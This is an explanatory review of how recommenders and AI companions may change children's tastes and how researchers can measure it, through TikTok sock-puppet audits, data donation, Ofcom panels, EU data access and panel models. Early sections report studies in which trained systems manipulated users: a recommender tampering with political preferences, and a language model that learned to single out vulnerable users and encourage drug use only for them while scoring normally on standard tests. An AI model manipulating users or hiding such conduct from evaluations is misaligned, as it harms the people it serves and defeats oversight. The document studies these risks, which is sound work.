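A recommender can change people's tastes without being instructed to. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, because there is more content for them or because people who have them are more engaged. Suppose a platform has 10,000 good football clips and 200 good drawing tutorials. A girl who loves drawing will run out of tutorials in a few weeks, so a system that maximises her viewing over a year could do better by turning her into a football fan.

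Carroll, Foote and colleagues illustrate the incentive with a small example. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, and his reaction to the first one he sees counts as −100. But it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. A system that adds up his reactions as they occur has a positive total from the third theory onwards, even though Bob would have objected at the start. They also prove a more general result for simple cases in which a user can change once and never change back. If the changed user's reactions score higher per step in the long run, changing him is always the best policy over a long enough period.

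A shorter horizon removes some of these incentives but creates others. Clickbait gets clicks now but reduces users' trust later, and only a system with a longer horizon would take that loss into account. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. The evidence that recommenders would act on such incentives again comes from simulations. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) describes one by Evans and Kasirzadeh, in which a simple recommender learned to tamper with users' political preferences. Evans and Kasirzadeh had programmed the simulated users to become more polarised after seeing opposing views.

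When developers train chatbots on users' ratings, they conventionally treat what a person wants as fixed and separate from the system. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that a lasting relationship with a chatbot can change what its user wants, and therefore the ratings. According to *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), developers typically collect ratings in single interactions, which is when chatbots that seek a relationship appeal most.

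Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy-style chats, some of these users wanted support for harmful habits, such as drug use, and gave good ratings when they got it. The model learned to encourage these habits. When only 2% of users rated it this way, it learned to identify them from cues in their background and encouraged only them, while giving the others sound advice. The trained model often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

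Real conversations offer weaker but related evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up than average. The users may have liked being flattered or wanted someone else to decide for them. The transcripts seldom show what people did or valued afterwards, so the study mostly measures the potential for influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that training on human feedback may reward manipulation, but notes that there is little evidence on how large the effects are.

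### When there is no settled taste to compare with

All of these methods need an initial preference. A nine-year-old who has never seen a chess board has no opinion about chess for a feed to distort, but a model would still need a number for her preference. A weight of 0.5 could mean that she likes chess and football equally or that she has never thought about either, and a feed could easily have more influence on her in the second case. In the research that Kanwal and Tran review, people often came to value an option more because they had chosen it, and this happened mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain.

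Weak preferences also make the baseline less certain. Without a feed, the girl might take up chess if she happens to sit next to a chess player at school, or football if she doesn't. She has many possible futures, and no method can identify which one the feed replaced. Researchers can still compare groups. If 300 out of 1,000 such children would take up chess without the feed and 150 do so with it, the feed has lowered the share by 15 percentage points, even though nobody can identify the children who would otherwise have played.

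The baseline also changes fastest in the years when children's use of these systems is growing. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and to their peers, so novelty and social approval matter more to them. A model fitted to adults would probably underestimate how much a thirteen-year-old's preferences would change without the feed, and so overestimate the feed's influence.

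A child's chat history, like her viewing record, does little to separate her existing tastes from the system's influence. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that a user's next message to a chatbot may partly reflect the chatbot's previous replies. A girl who asks an AI companion about streaming careers every day may have been interested in them before she started using it, or the companion may have kept bringing them up.

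Companions also have no equivalent of a random feed, since no child would keep talking to a chatbot that gave random replies. Researchers could instead compare a companion with a version of it that has no memory, a plainer chatbot, or a human friend. A companion that encouraged a shy boy to join a drama club might look more influential than a chatbot that only answers questions, but no more influential than a good friend.

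Children who don't use a system may still be affected by it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) reports simulations in which a feedback loop between people and language models reduced the diversity of people's beliefs. Real chat records also showed some loss of conceptual diversity around the release of new model versions, which the researchers regard as partial support for the hypothesis. If chatbots narrow the ideas in circulation, children who don't use them will also grow up with fewer ideas around them, and comparing users with non-users won't measure this part of the effect.

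### Which changes are unwanted

Even with a perfect estimate of the shift, the girl's parents would not know whether to worry about it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences a system should serve, including the initial ones, the final ones and those that would have developed without the system. Each rule either allowed influence that people might object to or was so cautious that the system could do very little. Serving the initial preferences can also leave a person unhappy. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an assistant helps a man achieve his greatest ambition, to be a poet, and he ends up with a life he dislikes.

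One approach is to ask the person, once grown up, whether they are glad their tastes changed as they did. Growing up involves acquiring tastes that a child could not have chosen in advance, and many adults are glad that somebody made them practise the piano. The adult also has to live with the result and can remember what came before. Kanwal and Tran include later endorsement among their conditions for acceptable influence. But a system can produce the approval along with the taste. If a feed turns a girl into a devoted fan of gambling streams, she may well say at 18 that she is glad it did. Defenders of this standard could require that the person still approve after learning how the taste came about, but some people will be loyal to their tastes even then. A person's answer may also change between 18 and 30.

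People who care most about autonomy look at how a preference changed. Two girls may both want to be doctors, one because she volunteered at a hospital and thought hard about it, the other because an AI companion praised the idea every evening. They may be equally happy, but the second girl's ambition seems less her own. Sharma and colleagues think each person must discover her own values, so a chatbot risks disempowering a user if it substitutes its judgement for hers, even when it is meant to help. This gives a fairly clear test for adults, who usually have values against which a choice can be checked. A nine-year-old has fewer, and she gets many of them from her parents. Sharma and colleagues accept that children appropriately defer to parents, and they judge deference by whether it distorts beliefs, value judgements or actions.

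An open future is a standard designed for children. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) discusses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's argument that adults keep some rights in trust for children until they are old enough to use them. On this view, someone who injures a baby's legs violates her future right to walk. Feinberg wanted children to reach adulthood with as many opportunities as possible. We can apply this standard without knowing what a girl will eventually want, since dropping mathematics at 14 closes off engineering either way. Kanwal and Tran similarly recommend that a system protect a person's options when it is unsure what she wants. But counting options doesn't settle which of them matter. A girl who practises the violin for four hours a day also gives up other futures, and few people would call that a wrong.

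Partly for such reasons, others ask directly whether the child is better off. Millum's *No right to an open future* argues that there is no compelling case for a separate right to an open future, and that the sound claims made in its name rest on the child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights. A welfare standard explains why parents would welcome a shift towards reading but fear an equally large one towards extreme dieting. It also allows a system to improve on the no-intervention baseline, which is the purpose of an educational app. Kanwal and Tran note that staying close to that baseline offers little protection when a person is already heading towards addiction or violence. But a welfare standard requires somebody to decide what is good for a child, and parents may not want a technology company to do so.

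Measurements can inform each of these views but can't show which is right. Researchers can ask the girl at 18 whether she is glad of the change, count the school subjects and hobbies she has kept, and record how well she sleeps and whether she has friends. They can also check whether the beliefs behind an ambition are accurate. In earlier research that Kanwal and Tran mention, students' educational preferences rested partly on inaccurate theories, and correcting those theories changed what the students wanted. But if she gave up mathematics because of a companion's flattery and is happy at 18 with no regrets, no further data will show whether her happiness outweighs the flattery.

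Many cases will be easier than that. If a chatbot tells a girl that most streamers earn a good living, and she drops mathematics, ends up miserable and regrets it, the result is bad by all four standards. The choice of baseline also involves a value judgement, because it determines which changes are attributed to the system. Researchers can limit the effect of that judgement by naming the baseline before they see the data and reporting the shift against more than one.

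## Auditing what platforms deliver to children

To work out how much a feed changed a girl's tastes, researchers also need to know what it showed her. They can't learn this from her screen time or the company's description of its algorithm. They can find out with an algorithmic audit, a systematic outside test of what a platform delivers. Researchers either run their own test accounts or collect records from real children, the children's devices or the company.

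### How test accounts work

A sock-puppet account is a test account that researchers run to imitate a user, such as a 16-year-old girl who likes gaming. They register it with a date of birth and connect through an internet address in the country they want to study. Because a new account has no history, a program first "seeds" it by searching for gaming videos and watching a couple of dozen to the end. The program then opens the recommended feed each day, watches whatever fits the interest and skips the rest. It records every video that appears, including the skipped ones, which many viewing histories leave out. People or a language model then label the videos by topic.

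The audit account's results are easier to interpret because it follows one fixed rule, so its taste never changes. A child's feed might fill with gaming clips over a month because her taste changed. If the same thing happens to the audit account, the cause must be the algorithm, the history it has built up on the account, or the videos in circulation.

Researchers measure the effect of a single trait by running accounts in pairs. If two accounts share an interest, gender, country and daily schedule but have different stated ages, a consistent difference between their feeds suggests that the platform treats the ages differently.

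### Advertising to minors on TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act bars platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors. But the Act counts a video as an ad only if someone pays the platform to promote it, so the ban doesn't cover a video that a make-up brand pays an influencer to post. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) used paired accounts to test how this gap affects teenagers on TikTok. They distinguished formal ads, which advertisers buy from TikTok, from disclosed ads, which creators label as commercial, and undisclosed ads, which promote something without a label.

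They set up four pairs of TikTok accounts in December 2025, one each for beauty, fitness, gaming and politics. One account in each pair was listed as 16 or 17 years old and the other as 20 or 21, a gap small enough that generational tastes should matter little. All the accounts used TikTok's website through German internet addresses, and the date of birth was the only sign of age. After a day of seeding, a program scrolled through both feeds in each pair at the same time, for an hour a day over ten days. When a language model judged that a video matched the account's interest, the program played it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it.

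A second model examined three frames of each video and labelled the type and topic of any ad. Two researchers checked 113 videos by hand and agreed with the model on the ad type in about nine out of ten. They dropped the politics pair, whose feeds had filled with AI-generated satire and Pakistani politics that were hard for both the model and the researchers to label. The remaining six accounts received 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 (19%) contained advertising. Ads made up 11% of the minors' videos and 23% of the adults', although the share for the minor interested in beauty was 26%.

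A gaming fan may see gaming ads simply because they are common on the platform. The researchers therefore defined profiling as a difference:

profiling effect = share of an account's ads that match its interest − share of ads on that topic among accounts of the same age group with other interests

For example, the gaming minor received 44 disclosed and undisclosed ads, and 41 of them (93.2%) were about gaming. The other two minors received 193 disclosed and undisclosed ads, none about gaming, so the effect is 93.2 percentage points.

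| Interest | Formal ads, minors | Formal ads, adults | Disclosed and undisclosed ads, minors | Disclosed and undisclosed ads, adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | −23.8 | 16.4 | 86.3 | 60.5 |
| Fitness | No ads received | 10.4 | 83.7 | 67.2 |
| Gaming | 33.3 | 14.4 | 93.2 | 87.3 |

Solarova and colleagues emphasise that profiling in minors' disclosed and undisclosed ads, which reach users as ordinary videos, was 5 to 8 times as strong as in adults' formal ads, which TikTok sells. The two groups in this comparison differ in type of ad as well as age. For disclosed and undisclosed ads alone, profiling was only 1.1 to 1.4 times as strong for minors as for adults, so most of the gap comes from the type of ad.

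The program had liked and bookmarked every gaming clip it identified, and the recommender may have treated sponsored gaming clips like any others. The profiling effect covers only ads, so it can't show whether TikTok favoured sponsored clips over ordinary ones, but the teenager sees a stream of ads on her favourite subject either way.

The researchers conclude that TikTok complied with the ban on profiled ads for minors. The evidence on profiling is thin, because the three minors received only 28 formal ads between them. The minor interested in gaming received seven, of which three were about gaming. This is a larger effect than for any of the adults, but the researchers consider seven ads too few to support a conclusion. The difference in the number of ads is stronger evidence that minors were treated differently, since the adults received 515 formal ads and the minors 28.

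The audit also used only one account for each combination of age and interest. Recommenders involve some chance, so identical accounts can receive different feeds, and the smaller gaps between minors and adults may be due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain the effects of over 80 points that appeared in all three minors' accounts.

### Does the feed drift?

Feeds can also change over time, even if the user's behaviour doesn't. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 accounts for up to 16 days to see whether TikTok leads users towards divisive material. The divisive topics were the flat-earth conspiracy theory, vaccination, climate change and US politics, with cooking as a comparison. The accounts had American internet addresses and stated ages of 18 to 24, so the results may not hold for children.

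They seeded 32 accounts with both cooking and a divisive topic. Videos on the two interests soon made up about 70% of the feeds, but nearly all of them were about cooking. Another 32 accounts started with only a divisive topic, although their programs also watched and liked any cooking videos that appeared. Over 15 days, the eight accounts for each topic received very different numbers of videos about it:

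| Topic | Videos on the topic |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccination | 126 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

In the first three groups, cooking videos eventually took over the feed. In the politics group, political videos grew to between 60% and 80% of the feed and stayed there. The most common hashtags for vaccines and politics were used a similar number of times, so the researchers doubt that popularity alone explains the difference. Whether TikTok narrows or dilutes a feed seems to depend on the topic.

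Four more accounts watched left-leaning and right-leaning political videos equally. On a scale from −1 (all left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning), their feeds started at about −0.7 and drifted to about −0.8. Pecher and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly reflect the news at the time. An audit would have to run for months to find out.

### Does "Not Interested" work?

Some children use the "not interested" button to steer their feeds, and two 12-year-olds in Ofcom's *Children's Online Insights Panel* (2026) said that TikTok's version had helped. They couldn't know what their feeds would have looked like if they hadn't used it, but an audit can estimate that.

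Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) copied TikTok accounts in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They recorded the data that the phone app sent to TikTok while an account was used to watch videos, changed the data to appear to come from a new account, and resent it, which gave the new account the same viewing history. In a test, four copies of an account whose history favored cooking received about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than three new accounts did. Researchers can use this method to start several accounts from one history, treat each differently and compare the results, which they can't do with a child.

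The main experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs for each. In each run, an account first showed interest in the topic while scrolling through 200 videos. By then, 38% to 45% of its feed was about the topic, compared with 1.5% to 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. The researchers then made four copies of the interested account. For the next 200 videos, two copies skipped everything, while the other two watched each video on the topic and marked it "Not Interested".

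Skipping videos and using the button both reduced the number of videos on the topic. In a smaller test on cooking, the topic made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that used the button. The button was clearly better than skipping in 10 of the 15 main runs.

In the last stage, one copy from each pair went back to watching the topic for 200 videos, while the other continued to reject it. The researchers counted a "relapse" if the copy that went back received significantly more videos on the topic than the other.

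| Topic | Button clearly better than skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after using the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A feed can relapse in this sense without returning to its earlier level, and a relapse isn't necessarily a fault. A girl who starts watching fitness videos again may want more of them. But if she is trying to avoid dieting videos and watches a few in a weak moment, the feed's responsiveness makes them harder to avoid. The button is also easy to miss, because users have to open the share menu or press and hold the video to find it.

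### What a test account cannot show

Solarova and colleagues showed that TikTok gives a 16-year-old's account many beauty ads if the account likes every beauty video. Because they used test accounts, which have no tastes to change, they could not show that the ads make any girl want make-up. The audit also does not show how many girls like every beauty video they see.

The program's rules can also create part of the result. In the drift audit, the programs liked every cooking video, so cooking would be expected to take over, and it often did. Kaplan and colleagues, by contrast, gave their accounts no new interest to replace the one they rejected. A child who tires of fitness clips will probably find something else to watch, and this may remove them from her feed more effectively than pressing any button would.

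Most of the accounts also had only one or two interests and were only days old. A real teenager may like football, horror films, a band and her friends' dance videos, and a platform may have five years of data on her. Platforms may show new accounts a wider mix of content while they gather data on what the user likes, so the results may not apply to established users.

An audit program with a 16-year-old's date of birth doesn't otherwise act like a 16-year-old, so a platform that estimates age from behaviour may not treat it as one. Some children also use accounts with a false age. Ofcom's *Children's Media Lives* (2026) describes Caleb, aged 9, whose Roblox profile gives his age as 16 to 17 after a friend apparently used AI to get round the age check. An audit with accounts registered as nine-year-olds would miss what Roblox delivers to him.

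### Records from real children

In data donation, users request their own records from a platform and give them to researchers. European data-protection law gives people a right to these records, and the large platforms have tools for downloading them. *Interactive visualizations for adolescents to understand and challenge algorithmic profiling* (Kondo, Dunnell and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 27 participants aged 12 to 16, including 16 in Japan. The participants agreed to take part, and their parents gave written consent. The researchers guided each participant through the downloads in a session of up to an hour, then helped by email with uploading the files.

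Twenty-two participants uploaded records from YouTube, 11 from Netflix and five from TikTok. Their histories ranged from 100 to 60,000 videos, and some went back to 2015, when those participants were four or five. TikTok's files held links and times but no titles, so the researchers looked up each video's caption. They used language models to write short descriptions and placed each video on a map, with similar videos close together. Participants could move a slider to see how their viewing had changed over the years.

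Many participants recognised themselves in the maps and remembered "phases". One 14-year-old traced a change in her taste to what girls at school liked, and another to changing schools. Others found interests on their maps they did not think they had. A 12-year-old whose map featured piano said she liked music but not piano. Some clusters, such as one for "writing assistance", came from adverts in the YouTube history. Researchers using these records to measure children's tastes would first have to remove the adverts, because the children did not choose them.

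The study shows that teenagers can, with help, retrieve years of records. Researchers can therefore wait until a child is 14 to find out what she watched at seven, provided that she had her own account and nobody deleted the history. The study can't show how feeds affect children in general, because it was about teenagers' understanding of profiling and its volunteers came mainly through schools and social media.

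Software on the child's device can record use as it happens, across many apps. When Ofcom tracked 701 British children, it recorded which apps and websites they opened and for how long, but not which videos they watched. Most of the children had only one device in the study. The software didn't work on Amazon Fire tablets, Chromebooks or games consoles, and parents of 398 of the children said their child used a console. Turning on a personal VPN, an app that hides a user's online activity, switched off the tracker on Apple's phones and tablets. Children may behave differently when they know someone is tracking them, though Ofcom expects this to wear off. Parents sometimes use the same device, and in its first study Ofcom had to exclude devices that adults had probably used.

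Screen recordings can capture the content that such logs miss. *Children's Media Lives* has visited over 50 children since 2014, returning to the same ones each year where possible. In the latest round, Ofcom interviewed 17 of them. Fifteen also took part in a second stage, which included a two-week diary and, for those with smartphones, short screen recordings of their scrolling. Because the children choose which clips to record, they can leave out anything embarrassing.

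Ofcom's *Children's Media Lives* uses repeated visits to document how children's tastes develop. In the previous year's report, eight-year-old Billy loved Minecraft so much that he had built a huge Minecraft LEGO world under his bed. By age 10, he was playing less and had got very into Harry Potter. The visits can't show whether a feed contributed to the change. Keeley, also 10, wants Charlotte Tilbury and Drunk Elephant products that she has seen on YouTube, but her older sisters have them too.

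Ofcom's newer panel study collects data more often but over a shorter period. In each of four rounds over a year, 18 children aged 8 to 17 kept a three-day diary every month, and most also gave an hour-long interview. Ofcom chose very active internet users, who may come across new trends and risks early, so their experiences may not be typical.

### Can children report what they saw?

Children remember little of what a platform has shown them, so researchers can't rely on asking them, though that would be much simpler. Many of the teenagers in the data-donation study could not recall watching videos in their own histories. This is hardly surprising, since a history of 60,000 videos averages more than 16 a day even if it covers ten years. In Ofcom's latest interviews, many children struggled to describe what they had been watching and called it "random" or "funny".

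The children in Ofcom's previous round also often underestimated the amount of marketing in their feeds. They recognised some obvious adverts but often missed sponsorship within videos. Missing labels may be one reason. In the TikTok audit, 223 of the 237 ads that reached minors outside the platform's formal advertising system had no label.

Children seem to remember the circumstances of their viewing better than which videos they watched. Many of the teenagers whom Kondo and colleagues interviewed could say what mood they had been in, what had led them to a subject or why they had given it up, sometimes years later. Researchers can therefore take the list of videos from records and ask the child about the reasons.

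Ofcom notes that surveys of how much time children spend online can be inaccurate because children may forget what they used or avoid mentioning services meant for adults, and because a survey can only ask about a small number of services. Logs contain errors too, so a difference between a child's answer and the log is not always the child's mistake. Some children in *Children's Media Lives* left calls running while they slept, which added hours to their screen time, and the tracking study counted any visit longer than a second.

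Survey and log totals can agree even if individual answers are wrong. Suppose one girl watches for 30 minutes a day and another for 90, and both report an hour. Their average is right, but their answers are identical, so researchers could not use them to link the girls' viewing time to their tastes. Misreporting can also make an effect look too large. If three hours of viewing a day lowers a girl's interest in science by 6 points and she reports only two hours, researchers will estimate a loss of 3 points per daily hour instead of 2.

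### Access to platforms' data by law

Platforms hold the fullest records, including what they recommended to each account and what the user did next. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms and search engines with over 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40(12), researchers can ask a company directly for public data, such as posts. Solarova and colleagues also rely on this provision to justify automated test accounts, which platforms' terms of service may forbid. Under Article 40(4), "vetted" researchers can request non-public data.

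According to the European Commission (2025), applicants for vetted access must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks or the measures against them, and publish their results free of charge. They must first check whether public data would be enough, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. In a lecture reported by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, the researcher Katrin Weller counted the protection of minors among the systemic risks, so a study of children's feeds could qualify.

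The system is still new. The European Commission (2025) adopted the detailed rules in July 2025, and national regulators began assessing applications that October, according to a statement published by the Medienrat (2025), a Belgian media regulator. They had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). The Commission has brought several proceedings to enforce the older right to public data, one of which led to a fine for X. In August 2026 it added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to the list of very large services, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026). All three matter for research on teenagers, but companion apps with fewer users remain outside the system.

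Vetted access will be harder to use for children than for adults. A platform can sort its records only by the ages it has on file, so Caleb's records would be among the teenagers'. Regulators also require safeguards for personal data, and a child's viewing history can reveal her health, sexuality or family troubles. Researchers may be able to study large groups without identifying anyone, but to find out whether a feed changed a particular girl's aspirations, they would have to link the platform's records of her feed to her questionnaire answers. They would probably need her agreement and her parents', and data donation may then be easier.

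Researchers elsewhere often have fewer options. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, argues that British researchers have had less access to data since X ended free academic access in 2023 and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle the next year. Regulators can demand more data. In October 2026, Meta, TikTok and X lost a court case against the British regulator Ofcom, which had asked them for figures such as how many users were exposed to harmful content (*Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*, The Straits Times, 2026). Such totals would show how common an exposure is, but not what an individual child saw before her tastes changed.

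### Auditing AI companions

To audit an AI companion, researchers must invent a character as well as a set of interests. They might create a 14-year-old girl who has just changed schools and is thinking of giving up drawing, although she is good at it. They register an account with a matching date of birth, and a person or a second language model plays the girl over many sessions. Raters then record whether each reply agrees with her, offers another view, suggests talking to a friend or encourages her to keep chatting.

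One conversation is weak evidence, because a chatbot can answer the same message in different ways and each answer affects what follows. If the product allows it, researchers can return to the point where the girl says she wants to quit drawing and generate the next reply 50 times. Suppose 30 replies encourage her to quit. The researchers can then change only her stated age, or only switch off the chatbot's memory of earlier sessions, and generate another 50 replies to see whether the number changes. This resembles copying a TikTok account, except that researchers can repeat a single reply.

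The way a model plays the teenager affects the result even more than the rules in a feed audit do. If she gives up drawing as soon as the companion hints at it, the companion will look highly persuasive, and if she argues like an adult, it may look harmless. Researchers can base her messages on how real teenagers write, and have several people or models play her. They also need to test the product children use, with its age checks, memory and hidden instructions, because the underlying model may behave differently in the simulated conversations developers use to score it.

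Real conversations would be better evidence of what companions tell children, but they are far more private than a list of videos. Kondo and colleagues considered collecting chatbot logs and decided against it, partly because they would have had to send the text to an outside company for processing. Researchers could reduce the privacy risk by analysing the conversations on the child's device and collecting only the results, such as how often the companion mentioned a career.

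### Repeating an audit for years

A single audit can soon be out of date. In November 2026, less than a year after Solarova and colleagues ran their accounts, the EU told TikTok to change its For You feed, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

To track a platform for years, researchers could run the same program with new accounts every three months. Since the accounts would always be equally old, a change in the results would point to a change in the platform or its content. Accounts with no interests would help separate the two. If gaming's share rises by 10 points both in their feeds and in a gaming fan's, the platform probably has more gaming videos. A second set of accounts could stay active throughout, with birth dates that take them from 13 to 18, to show how a feed changes as its user gets older. Whenever the researchers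 replace the model that labels the videos, they should use the new model to relabel some old videos and check that the labels match.

Auditors would also need more accounts than most audits have used. Suppose the share of gaming videos varies between identical accounts with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. To estimate the difference between two ages to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, auditors would need about 31 accounts of each age (2 × (1.96 × 10 ÷ 5)²). Thousands of videos from one account cannot replace additional accounts, because those videos all reflect the same history.

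Researchers could connect what a platform delivers with what children come to want by combining the audit with a panel that questions the same children every year. The children would donate their viewing records, and the researchers would build test accounts with the same mix of interests and stated ages. With permission, they might copy a child's history into several accounts to see what the platform would have recommended if she had been older or had used "Not Interested". They would have to estimate how she responded to each video, because a TikTok history with only links and times doesn't include her responses.

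The repeated audit would also show when a platform changes how it treats one age group. If TikTok halved the number of beauty ads for users under 16 in March, researchers could use the audit to date the change and measure its size. The panel could then show whether the tastes of 15-year-olds began to diverge from those of 16-year-olds.

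## Following the same children for years

In a panel study, researchers ask the same children the same questions at intervals, in rounds called waves. Unlike a single survey, a panel records the order of events. If 13-year-olds who watch many gaming clips also want to stream games for a living, the clips may have given them the idea, or they may watch the clips because they already had it. Yearly answers from age 9 onwards can show which usually came first. The order doesn't settle what caused what, because something else may have changed both, and researchers disagree about how to analyse the answers.

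### Theories of media effects

Cultivation theory, developed in 1970s television research, holds that heavy viewers gradually come to think the real world resembles the one on screen. *Longitudinal Associations Between Materialism and Problematic Smartphone Use in Adolescence* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to phones. Teenagers who keep seeing exaggerated wealth may conclude that nearly everyone is rich, and come to value possessions more. The theory suited a time when a few channels showed everyone much the same programmes. Hours of viewing were a reasonable measure of exposure then, but they are a much poorer measure on personalised feeds.

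Viewers also choose what they watch. In a reinforcing spiral, a child's tastes lead her to certain content, which strengthens those tastes and leads her to more of it. *Counter-Stereotypical Career-Related Media Content and Adolescents’ Professional Sexism* (Vranken, Devos and Vandenbosch) describes such a loop for beliefs about work. Teenagers with traditional ideas about men's and women's jobs tend to pick programmes that match, which may then reinforce those ideas. On a feed, the recommender selects much of the content, so the loop could run faster than it did with television.

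In 2013, Valkenburg and Peter proposed the differential susceptibility model, in which the same exposure affects some children more than others, depending on their personality, age and surroundings. For example, a video about a female engineer may affect a girl more if she has never met one.

### Two ways to model a panel

Suppose researchers record each year how many gaming clips a child watches (x) and how much she wants to stream games for a living (y). They express both in standard deviations above or below that year's average. The cross-lagged panel model predicts each score from both of the previous year's scores:

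x_t = a·x_{t−1} + b·y_{t−1} + error

y_t = c·y_{t−1} + d·x_{t−1} + error

Here a and c describe how much of each score carries over to the next year. Selection is measured by b, which is how strongly interest predicts later viewing, and d measures the apparent effect of viewing on later interest. Cultivation theory predicts a positive d. A reinforcing spiral requires both b and d to be positive. Under differential susceptibility, d varies between children.

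Such a spiral can easily die out. Suppose a and c are 0.5, b is 0.2 and d is 0.1, and a popular new game makes a girl watch one standard deviation more than she otherwise would this year. Compared with what it would have been without the game, her interest will be 0.10 higher next year, 0.10 higher the year after and 0.08 higher the year after that. The spiral would grow by itself only if b × d were larger than (1 − a) × (1 − c), but here b × d is 0.02 and (1 − a) × (1 − c) is 0.25.

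A more serious problem is that the model can produce an effect where there is none. Suppose gaming clips influence nobody. Each child has a usual level of viewing and a usual level of interest, which never change and account for 60% of the variance in the yearly scores. The rest is chance. The two usual levels correlate at 0.5, perhaps because children with older brothers who play games tend to be high on both. Interest in one year then correlates at 0.6 with interest in any other year, and viewing correlates with interest at 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, whichever years researchers compare. The cross-lagged model turns these correlations into

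d = (0.3 − 0.6 × 0.3) ÷ (1 − 0.3²) = 0.12 ÷ 0.91 ≈ 0.13

With 1,000 children, this false effect would be about five times its standard error, so it would easily pass a significance test. It arises because one year's answer is an imperfect guide to a girl's usual interest. If two girls give the same answer at 11, the one who watches more clips probably has the higher usual interest and happened to answer below her usual level that year. At 12 she will probably answer higher, and the rise appears in the model as an effect of the clips.

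Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, demonstrated this kind of error with simulations. They proposed a version with random intercepts, which splits each score into the average for the wave (m or n), the child's own stable distance from that average (X or Y), and her departure from her usual level in that wave (p or q):

x_t = m_t + X + p_t

y_t = n_t + Y + q_t

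The lagged equations then apply only to the departures:

p_t = a·p_{t−1} + b·q_{t−1} + error

q_t = c·q_{t−1} + d·p_{t−1} + error

Now d is a within-person effect. It describes whether a girl who watches more than usual for her is more interested than usual for her a year later, provided the questions keep their meaning as she grows. In the example, departures from a girl's usual levels are pure chance, so d is zero. The model needs at least three waves of data, because two cannot separate stable differences from carry-over. In the example, interest at the first and third waves would still correlate at 0.6, whereas the cross-lagged model predicts a drop to 0.38.

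Dai and colleagues saw a lagged effect disappear in this way. They surveyed 3,029 Chinese pupils, aged 12 on average, about materialism and phone use that the pupils struggled to control, in 2019, 2020 and 2021. Each predicted a later rise in the other in the cross-lagged model, but not when random intercepts were added. The stable levels of the two still correlated at 0.62. More materialistic pupils thus tended to have more phone problems, but there was no sign that a change in one led to a change in the other.

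Model fit doesn't fully settle which model is right. The random-intercept model fitted these data better than the basic cross-lagged model. But when Dai and colleagues let the first wave predict the third directly, the cross-lagged model fitted better still, and its lagged effects remained. They point out that the extra paths may themselves reflect stable differences between pupils.

### Objections to the random-intercept model

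Random intercepts account for stable influences, such as a child's temperament, but not for those that change. According to *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression*, the model can therefore produce much the same false findings as the older one. Suppose a girl moves to a new school at 12, gets a phone for the journey and makes friends who stream games. Her viewing may rise that year and her interest the next, even if the clips had no effect.

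Researchers can measure such events and add them to the model, but Mund, Johnson and Nestler (2021) caution in *Changes in Size and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates in Within-Person Models* that this can change what the estimates mean as well as their size. Researchers can also use a marginal structural model, which Mulder, Luijken and colleagues (2024) compare with the panel models in *Causal Effects of Time-Varying Exposures*. It gives extra weight to children whose exposure was unusual given their history. If 80 of 100 girls who change school become heavy viewers and 20 don't, researchers count each heavy viewer 1.25 times and each of the others five times, so that each group stands for all 100. They weight girls who stay at their schools in the same way, so that heavy and light viewers no longer differ in how many changed school. This method relies on fewer assumptions about the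 shape of the relationships, but it still can't correct for events that nobody recorded.

Survey waves that are too far apart can also miss short-lived effects. Suppose a week of heavy viewing raises a girl's interest by 0.3 standard deviations, and half of the rise disappears every two months. After a year, less than 0.005 remains, and an annual survey will miss it. Even if only lasting tendencies count as preferences, the effect could matter, because frequent viewing could keep renewing it and she might choose her school subjects while it lasts. In an annual panel, this would appear mainly as a correlation between viewing and interest in the same wave, which doesn't show which one influenced the other. Researchers can reduce the problem by adding a few weeks of short phone surveys to each annual wave.

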